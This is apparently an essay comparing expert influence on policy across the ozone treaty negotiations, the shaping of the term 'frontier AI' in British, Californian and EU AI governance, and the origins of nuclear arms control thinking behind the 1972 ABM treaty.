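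### From Vienna to Montreal

When diplomats met in Vienna in March 1985, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which most of them had already banned at home. The European Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity, which it already had. Neither proposal would have required its sponsors to change much. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes the resulting Vienna Convention as a first step "guided by science". The convention mostly committed countries to do more research together, and it set no limits on CFCs.

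Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ground-based ozone measurements that the Survey had taken at Halley Bay since the 1950s. The October average had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. One hundred units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level (NOAA, 2026), so the layer had thinned from about three millimetres to two.

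No model had predicted the hole, because the models covered only reactions between gases. Each winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on their particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone much faster. In 1985 scientists did not know about these reactions, and some suspected the sun or shifting air currents instead.

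Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, organised an assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries. Its sponsors included NASA, two UN bodies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. Until then, governments had mostly relied on separate national reports and could quote whichever suited them. The joint report, published in 1986, found that atmospheric levels of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years. It projected that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually cut global ozone by about 9%.

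Late that year the United States proposed to freeze CFCs and then cut them by as much as 95%. Some of President Reagan's cabinet objected, and newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel preferred hats and sunglasses to regulation. But in June 1987 Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA. On 16 September 1987 negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% and, by the end of the 1990s, by 50%. Developing countries got ten extra years. The 50% figure was a diplomatic compromise between the American and European positions, and it was well below the cut of about 85% that the EPA had calculated was needed just to hold chlorine levels steady.

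The treaty also required members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. Within weeks, scientists who had flown instruments through the hole reported that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide was highest, as the chlorine theory implied. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, another international group under Watson, reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996. A new fund helped poorer countries end their production by 2010.

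### Haas's case for the experts

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) attributes much of the timing and strictness of these rules to a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies. They influenced decisions by persuading individuals or taking over decision-making channels.

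Some of the members Haas identified were close to power. A chart of them, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland and Molina, Watson at NASA, Paul Crutzen at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, and Farman in Britain. It also includes John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, who ran the State Department bureau responsible for the talks. Benedick was the chief American negotiator.

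Haas compares scientists' access to policymakers across countries. In the United States, scientists could brief the people who wrote the negotiating position, which was among the strictest. In Britain and France, scientists had much less access, chemical companies had more, and both governments resisted deep cuts. Britain was one of the most reluctant countries in the negotiations, even though Farman's team found the ozone hole while working for a British institute.

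Haas recommends this kind of comparison, but the countries also differed in other ways. American companies had already lost the aerosol market and feared that Congress would restrict them further while their European competitors carried on. American environmental groups were stronger, and one had sued the EPA to make it act. British and French manufacturers had a large export trade to protect. Access to scientists may also have mattered, but a comparison of so few countries can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

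Counting Benedick and Negroponte as members is also a problem, because if the diplomats who pushed for the treaty belong to the community, it had access to the State Department by definition. Haas needs evidence that scientists changed what officials were willing to do. The best example may be a meeting in Würzburg in April 1987, where modellers from several countries ran the same possible treaties through their separate models. All the models showed ozone loss unless countries controlled a broad range of chemicals. Negotiators got the results later that month, and the list of controlled gases grew to include halons, bromine compounds used in firefighting.

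Participants wrote much of the history of these negotiations. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe the issue's contributors as scientists, diplomats, regulators, activists and scholars "intimately involved" in protecting the ozone layer. These contributors know things nobody else does, but they also have reason to remember the negotiations as a victory for science.

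### The hole and the choice of words

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin disputes Haas's account. She argues that agreed science did not produce the treaty, because the same findings were compatible with very different policies. In her view, it mattered more how "knowledge brokers", people working between science and government, presented the findings, and how the ozone hole changed which presentations sounded reasonable. Brokers at the EPA, for example, talked about the total chlorine accumulating in the atmosphere. CFCs last for decades, so even a modest rate of emissions looked alarming on that measure. Anyone who talked instead about ozone lost so far could still say in 1986 that hardly any had disappeared outside Antarctica.

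The timing supports Litfin on the ozone hole. In Vienna, diplomats knew the chlorine theory but could not agree on any limits. Two and a half years later they agreed on a 50% cut, though the proposed mechanism was the same and the projected global loss was smaller than in 1979. They had formally agreed to leave the hole out of their deliberations because nobody could yet explain it, and the results of the flights that tied it to chlorine came out just after the signing. Still, it is hard to believe that the negotiators ignored it.

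But without the 1974 theory, officials would not have known from the hole alone that they should cut CFCs, and they might have spent years looking for a cause. Litfin's brokers also overlap with the policymakers in Haas's community, so part of the disagreement is over whether presenting science persuasively counts as expert influence. Haas's account is strongest for the period after 1987, when the flights and the Trends Panel established the cause and measured the damage, and governments went from a 50% cut to a ban in under three years.

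### What DuPont wanted

DuPont, the American company that invented the Freon brand, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It changed its position several times.

| Date | Science and treaty | DuPont |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | Disputes the theory, but promises to stop production if credible evidence shows a threat to health |
| About 1980 | US aerosol ban is in force; EPA considers limits on other uses | Opposes further limits and winds down most of its research on substitutes |
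| September 1986 | Scientists have reported the hole; the joint assessment is out | Supports an international limit on CFCs |
| 4 March 1988 | Countries have signed the Montreal Protocol | Its chairman tells senators that the evidence does not call for dramatic cuts |
| 24 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reported nine days earlier | Announces that it will phase out CFCs |

The cynical explanation is that DuPont expected to make money. Its early research had found possible substitutes, but they cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and, unlike an American law, would also bind DuPont's European competitors. This explains the 1986 change fairly well, because by then the company had good reason to expect some kind of regulation.

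Commercial interest does less to explain March 1988. DuPont's commercial prospects barely changed between the 4th and the 24th, but the Trends Panel published its findings in that time, and a DuPont scientist had taken part in the work. The company also had an old promise to keep. Still, CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had restarted work on substitutes two years earlier. A company with more at stake and nothing else to sell might have found the same evidence less convincing.

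Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies' control of technology shaped the treaty's rules more than most accounts recognize. Those accounts usually describe governments setting standards and companies inventing whatever they need to comply, which Falkner considers partly true. But ozone loss seemed to call for a technological solution, and the companies knew best which substitutes would work and how soon they could deliver them. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created demand. In 1980, when it had made no such offer, governments had found deep cuts much harder to imagine.

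### What the treaty achieved

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The 2022 assessment, the latest published in full, projects that if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

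The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 a strong polar vortex made it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, an ozone scientist quoted by NOAA, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the original controls will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

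Parties to the treaty turned the assessments into a permanent system, with one panel on atmospheric science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the science panel's report every four years. The co-chairs of the 2026 edition, due in full at the end of the year, come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A government that disputes the science now has to dispute a report its own experts may have helped write.

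### What industry's help cost

The technology panel needed people who knew how refrigerators and fire extinguishers work, many of whom worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. This often went well. For example, electronics companies had insisted that they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards, until their engineers found other solvents and ways to skip the cleaning. Industry experts also contribute to the science reports. NOAA lists Helen Walter-Terrinoni of the Air Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, a trade association, as a chapter author for the 2026 assessment.

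But chemical companies favoured replacements that they could make and sell. The first were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy some ozone. Next came hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. Governments did not agree to cut HFCs until the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the cuts will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Global production and consumption of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), more than three decades after companies began selling them to replace CFCs.

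The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products such as plastics. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption was based on the assumptions that only about 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Instead, use has grown and more escapes than expected. The study estimates that this will delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Space debris could extend the delay to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In November 2025, treaty members postponed a decision on feedstocks.

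It's unclear how much industry's involvement is to blame for this. Without HCFCs and HFCs, governments might have kept CFCs for longer, which would have been worse for the ozone layer and the climate. The feedstock exemption also had some logic, since a company that turns a chemical into plastic has little reason to let it leak. The mistake was to keep assuming that little would leak long after production started growing.

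### Why the experts could win

Scientists could check what governments and companies told them. In 2018, researchers at NOAA found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. There is now a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants. These checks depend on monitoring stations, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. In November 2026, treaty members failed to agree on how to run new stations in regions that have few.

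It also helped that the cause was a short list of manufactured chemicals. CFCs have almost no natural sources, so scientists could compare the amount in the air with the amount companies had sold. And because a few companies made most of the supply, governments could control production without policing every refrigerator owner.

Halon 1301 shows why substitutes matter. It destroys ozone much more effectively than CFCs do, and the evidence against it is just as good. Yet airlines still carry it to put out fires because nobody has an effective alternative, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes.

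## How AI risks were defined for policymakers

Since 2023, governments in Britain, California and elsewhere have built policies around "frontier AI", a phrase that roughly means the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. The phrase has no fixed meaning, unlike the names of the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol. CFC-11 is the same molecule in every laboratory, so negotiators could argue about which chemicals to restrict without arguing about what each one was. Whoever defines "frontier AI" also decides which companies a rule covers and which dangers seem to belong to the category, so the history of the phrase shows fairly directly who defined the problem.

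### Where the definition came from

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) traces the use of “frontier” for AI back to at least 2018. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave officials a definition. It applied the term “frontier AI” to any foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) so capable that it could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper also proposed safety standards for such models, a requirement that developers register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

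Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company as an affiliation. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage were at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, also listed OpenAI. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Yonadav Shavit, of Harvard, worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Three of the six lead authors were company staff, but no chief executive signed, and the paper carried a note that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim.

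The definition covers models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought no model then in use had them, but they expected developers to discover such capabilities late or by accident, so they wanted the rules to apply in advance. They gave four examples of dangerous models: one that helps a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, one that spreads highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control by deceiving people. Some of them would have preferred to cover any project that pushes beyond existing capabilities, dangerous or not. They admitted their wording was too vague for a law. They also warned that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up favouring those companies.

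### Copied, adapted or already in the air

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would share safety knowledge with policymakers and others (Anthropic, 2023). Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation and perhaps the first real lobby for AI. The Forum defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition no longer mentioned danger and, read literally, covered no existing model.

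People in and around the Forum's founding companies probably already used the term, and the paper and the Forum both adopted it. The Forum followed the paper by only three weeks, and companies seldom set up a joint body that quickly. An earlier paper on testing for extreme risks, led by a Google DeepMind researcher, had also discussed models at the frontier that May. The Forum may still have taken the term from the later paper, since three of its four founding companies employed people who co-wrote it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the fourth, appears in its acknowledgments. Only drafts or emails from that spring could settle the matter.

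When the UK government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI research team, the team was called the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In the team's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth wrote that more capable systems might significantly increase risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. A minister told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating those risks.

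The taskforce's definition, as quoted by UKTN (2023), began with "highly capable foundation models", went on to "dangerous capabilities" that are "sufficient" to do harm, and ended with "public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had used the same phrases in the same order. The main change was that they wrote of posing severe risks to public safety, while the taskforce wrote of severely threatening it. Two groups working separately would be very unlikely to produce such similar wording, so the taskforce's definition was copied from the paper. One likely route was Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the paper and was about to join the taskforce on secondment.

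Within three weeks, the UK government was using a different definition. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to that November's meeting at Bletchley Park, applied the term to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is very close to the Forum's version, but the added words "match or" include existing models, which the Forum had oddly left out. In this case, officials openly acknowledged that they were building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

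The word "frontier" is harder to trace into California law. State senator Scott Wiener put it in the title of a 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then asked three scholars for advice on generative AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), defined frontier models simply as the most capable foundation models. Its examples included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, which were not members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anderljung, Brundage and Hadfield reviewed a draft of the report, and Rishi Bommasani had earlier commented on a draft of theirs.

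Three months later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example and that President Biden's 2023 executive order later used. The overlap in people and numbers suggests a common origin, but it doesn't show that Wiener needed the paper, because "frontier" was a common term by 2025. The 2026 news report on researchers who favour slowing AI also used it.

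European Union officials managed without the term "frontier AI". The EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI", a phrase Anderljung and colleagues deliberately avoided so that nobody would confuse the two. The Act still has a stricter tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". European lawmakers arrived at a similar category under another name, which makes it less likely that a few authors' choice of term was decisive.

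### What the term brings into view

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes three ways to define a frontier model: by the computing power used to train it, by how it compares with other models, and by the dangerous things it can do. Britain used the comparative definition at Bletchley. Under that definition, a model that can help an amateur build a weapon would count as frontier AI in March, when it is the best in the world, but not in December, after ten others have overtaken it. It could still help build the weapon, and far more people may have it by then. For this reason, Elizabeth Seger and others proposed the term "highly capable foundation models".

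All three definitions leave out narrow systems, which are built for one task. If the police arrest the wrong person because face-recognition software made a false match, the cause is a specialised program and the officers who trusted it. Testing a chatbot would reveal nothing about that case. The danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, by contrast, plausibly grows as general models improve, and a handful of companies build the best ones. The remedies that follow are tests before release and duties on those companies. The Institute for Law & AI points out that people who expected powerful AI to come from brain–computer interfaces would instead be debating medical consent and privacy.

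The definition alone does not determine which dangers make the list. Anderljung and colleagues included disinformation among their four examples in 2023, but the British government left misinformation off the summit's main agenda a few months later. Their examples did not include automated AI research, but the Institute for Law & AI later found the ability to build new AI systems in existing lists of critical capabilities. Automated AI research does not hurt anyone directly, but the fear is that it would make the other dangers arrive faster than safeguards against them. Lab leaders and their allies largely share this belief, though many other experts doubt it.

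The UK government explicitly chose to concentrate the Bletchley summit on misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It considered bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation better dealt with in other international forums and by each country. It also limited the meeting to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to widen the scope weeks before the summit.

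### Where the other risks went

Most of the risks left out of the Bletchley summit's scope stayed on the policy agenda. The British government referred them to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. These forums already existed, and several had been working on AI for years, so the referral was not necessarily a way to drop the issues. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union issued at Bletchley also said that fairness, bias and privacy needed to be addressed, and it brought back disinformation as a problem that frontier systems might make worse.

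Lawmakers gave discrimination a fair amount of attention. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Colorado had passed a law requiring developers and users of AI to take care that automated decisions do not discriminate. They also reported that many states had tightened consent or governance rules since 2018 for automated systems whose decisions have legal effects. Utah required many chatbots to identify themselves as artificial. The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. These laws may do little without enforcement, as may laws on frontier models.

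Jobs received less attention. Bommasani and colleagues put labour and the environmental effects of data centres outside their scope, and none of the state laws they described deals with people who lose work to AI. Concentration of power is a harder case because a frontier policy can make it worse. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licences could centralise power in the companies that hold them, and wanted governments to police abuses of market dominance as well. That concern did not clearly fit either of the summit's two categories. Legislatures had their own reasons to avoid a fight over automation or the size of technology companies, so the word "frontier" did not necessarily push these subjects out.

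African governments hardly adopted the frontier agenda. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development. Six of the 14 (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) gave safety little prominence. Where governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. In its strategy, Kenya also objected to "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the general mood with the words "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

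Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier risk, but this evidently did not make the issue a priority at home. Iluobe and Selvan consider the neglect of longer-term dangers a failing and thank attendees of an effective altruism conference for their ideas, so they are not neutral about what these governments should have said. They also relied on their own judgment to code the documents. But any bias would have led them to look hard for frontier concerns, and they found few.

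Some writers from poorer countries object to ranking existential risk above other AI risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but questions treating it as the most important risk. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that came before large language models, and argues that wealthy countries may reduce future suffering while ignoring existing suffering.

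### Testing the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the strongest experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Respondents saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Respondents then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are, and how much they would matter.

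Frightening headlines about existential risk modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms would have fallen at the same time, but in the first experiment it rose by 0.18. Only one result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, respondents thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

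This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which reading about one frightening risk leaves people less able to worry about others. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with a two-day summit and 100 seats has to leave something out, as does an official with one team of engineers. Reading five headlines is also different from years of meetings with the same advisers. Measuring crowding out among officials would require counting the hearings, staff and money that each kind of risk received before and after 2023, and comparing governments that adopted the frontier agenda with those that did not.

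The evidence on officials is patchy and mixed. The House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, so at least some British legislators heard these fears and resisted them. American state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, when the debate over frontier AI was already prominent, though ChatGPT alone might explain the bills. By contrast, ministers described the taskforce's original £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI, then renamed the team to reflect its work on risk, so if anything lost attention there, it was probably adoption.

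Studies of texts can show which ideas were available to policymakers, but rarely which ones they adopted. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a manifesto from people who fear AI will cause human extinction, one from accelerationists, and one from critics of AI's present harms. They argue that each camp in its own way makes AI's course look predetermined, and so narrows the choices that governments consider. One text per camp is a small sample, and the first came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is far more pessimistic than the companies in the Forum. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which found that different groups described the dangers in conflicting ways and often disagreed with lawmakers about how to regulate. European officials, at least, had many competing definitions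 available to them.

### The case against the word, and for it

Schneier and Sanders dislike the frontier metaphor. Americans used it to excuse taking land and resources from other people, and Schneier and Sanders think AI companies use it to excuse taking copyrighted text and paying Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to sort through horrifying material. They compare the companies to miners in the California gold rush, who pushed into territory where the rules were unclear and hoped the law couldn't keep up. They would prefer publicly governed models and more widely shared profits.

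British officials used the word "frontier" to justify inspecting AI companies' models, and California's legislature used it to impose duties on those companies. The idea that the word gives companies permission to break rules fairly describes some of the industry's conduct, but it explains little about why governments adopted the word when they wanted new rules.

A more damaging criticism is that the word draws attention to imagined harms over real ones. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. These harms have identifiable victims, and a government could act on them without settling any dispute about the future. The companies warning of extinction also sell products that contribute to some of these harms.

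Defenders answer that the two concerns can coexist. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the unusual behaviour of frontier systems made it reasonable to give them their own summit, and that this was no reason to neglect older kinds of AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, appeals to a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This rule justifies looking into a danger, but doesn't determine how much of a summit should be devoted to it.

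The defenders' best evidence came after 2023, when cyberattack by general-purpose AI was still a forecast that critics could reasonably call speculative. By June 2026, the US government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos models because of their hacking ability, which even the security experts who objected to the restrictions did not deny. The people who put offensive cyber capability on the list were right to do so, and governments that had hired testers were better prepared than those that had not.

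It is less clear how far this supports the rest of the list. Models could already write and debug code in 2023, and the cyber forecast extended that ability. Loss of control also depends on what a model would try to do, and success at hacking on request is weak evidence about that. The harms that critics put first had already happened, so the case for them did not rest on forecasts.

### Two attempts at an ozone-style assessment

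Ozone negotiators eventually had one scientific report that all sides accepted as a starting point. Governments have tried twice to create something similar for AI. After the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review existing research and report every year.

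| | Ozone assessments | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, including some from industry | About 100 experts; some 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity |
| Main evidence | Measurements from stations, aircraft and satellites | Published research and company disclosures | Published research |
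| Access without producers' consent | Yes, to the atmosphere | Only to models that anyone can download | Only to models that anyone can download |

The AI reports compare well on authorship because no company controls either text and the UN panel includes people from more of the world than the Bletchley summit did. Officials at the summit commissioned the first full International AI Safety Report from the experts closest to the debate about frontier AI, and it covered a much wider range of risks than the summit had. It used the term "general-purpose AI" and discussed jobs, bias, privacy, market concentration and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control.

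AI differs from the chemical industry mainly in how much access outsiders have. Scientists could check a chemical company's figures by measuring the air, but to check an AI company's figures about its best model, they usually need the company's permission to test it. They also may not know that a stronger unreleased model exists. Hogarth wrote in 2023 that without neutral testers, companies would be "marking their own homework". His solution still depended on the companies' promise to give his team deep access to their models.

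The AI assessments also draw on a small group of people. Bengio advised the taskforce and reviewed *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley, before chairing the international report. In 2025 he also reviewed the California draft. Agreement among these documents should therefore not count as independent confirmation. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, also reviewed the British and Californian papers, so a prominent sceptic had a chance to object. Robert Watson was similarly involved throughout the organisation of ozone science, but anyone who suspected him of error could check the measurements.

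## How arms control ideas moved from experts into a treaty

Nuclear strategists had to rely on reasoning alone, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. They had little to measure, unlike ozone scientists, who could settle an argument by flying instruments through the ozone hole. The strategists' ideas still ended up in a treaty in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nearly all defences against each other's missiles, partly on the theory that such defences would make war more likely.

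The standard account of how this happened is Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), which credits an American epistemic community. Adler describes a kind of evolution in which experts invent ideas, politicians select some of them, the selected ideas spread abroad, and some of them last. Unlike Haas's ozone scientists, who worked in several countries at once, Adler's arms controllers were a national group. They won over much of their own government first, then approached the Soviets with its backing.

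### The inventors and who paid them

In the 1950s the superpowers mostly exchanged disarmament proposals without reaching agreement. A group of Americans at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, wanted something more modest. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter argued that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, so deterrence depended far more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on the total number. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND and then Harvard, added that each side had an interest in removing the other's temptation to strike first.

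Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the programme in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as cooperation between enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. By that definition, a country could sometimes advance arms control by adding weapons, such as missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find.

The scientists in the group knew the weapons because they had built them. Jerome Wiesner of MIT had worked on air defence, Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky had helped make the first atomic bomb. Many of the strategists and scientists met at a summer study near Boston in 1960.

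Within a few years, several of them held government jobs. President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser and created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara hired Charles Hitch, Alain Enthoven and Henry Rowen from RAND. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor close to Schelling, ran the Pentagon's international security office under President Johnson, and Halperin later joined that office.

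The arms control experts did not agree about everything. Adler calls their community a collection of factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Some of those factions later split over missile defence.

### Why a shield could invite an attack

The community's central causal belief sounds wrong at first, but McNamara's figures help explain it. In a September 1967 speech, he said that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He argued that the United States deterred an attack by being able to do that much damage even after a Soviet first strike.

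Suppose two countries have 1,000 weapons each, a surprise attack would destroy half of the victim's weapons, and neither government would risk having 400 land on its cities. Then suppose each country builds a defence around its cities that can stop 300 weapons.

| | No defences | Each side can stop 300 | Each side then builds up to 1,400 weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's weapons that survive a surprise attack | 500 | 500 | 700 |
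| Weapons that land on the attacker in reply | 500 | 200 | 400 |
| Weapons that land if one side fires everything at the other's cities | 1,000 | 700 | 1,100 |

An attacker would suffer 500 hits in reply without defences, which is more than it will risk, but 200 with them. The defence stops 60% of a weakened reply but only 30% of a full attack, so it helps the side that shoots first more than the side that waits. Each government can work this out and knows that the other can too. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace might attack because it fears being attacked first.

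If the two governments see this danger, they will probably build more weapons. To be sure of landing 400 in reply to an attack, each now needs 700 weapons to survive it, and therefore 1,400 in total. This would restore deterrence at great expense, but a full attack would then land 1,100 weapons, more than before either government built a shield.

The example assumes that the defence works, or at least that the other side thinks so. This was awkward for the scientists, who also argued that missile defences would not work, because an enemy has no reason to fear a useless defence. McNamara answered that a government planning its forces must assume "a worst plausible case". Cautious planners probably do think this way, but the assumption made the theory harder to test, since it then predicted much the same reaction to a good defence as to a bad one.

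### What the politicians selected

On 4 January 1967 Johnson heard both sides of the debate over missile defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to protect 25 cities with a system called Nike-X. Their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, also made an argument about stability. He said Nike-X would make the Soviets more cautious in a crisis and deny them a first strike, according to the White House memorandum *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*. McNamara put the cost at $40 billion over ten years, although the official estimate for building it was $13 billion.

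The four men who had served as the president's science adviser since 1957 all opposed the Nike-X plan. James Killian called anything beyond a limited system "extremely dangerous". Kistiakowsky opposed even a limited one because he thought the pressure to expand it would be irresistible. Wiesner said both countries would overbuild in response, so more people would die in a war. York agreed and advised doing nothing for now. Johnson said in summary that the chiefs wanted the full system and "the scientists say No".

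He then approved a limited system anyway. By August McNamara was drafting the announcement of a "thin" defence aimed at China, as Rostow's *Memorandum* to President Johnson (1967) shows. In the same speech, McNamara argued that a heavy system would fail because the Soviets would enlarge their forces until they cancelled it out, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He also warned of pressure to expand the thin one. Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, called the speech the most puzzling part of the affair and looked to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation. A critic in the New York Review of Books called it McNamara's "surrender to Johnson" and a victory for military-industrial interests.

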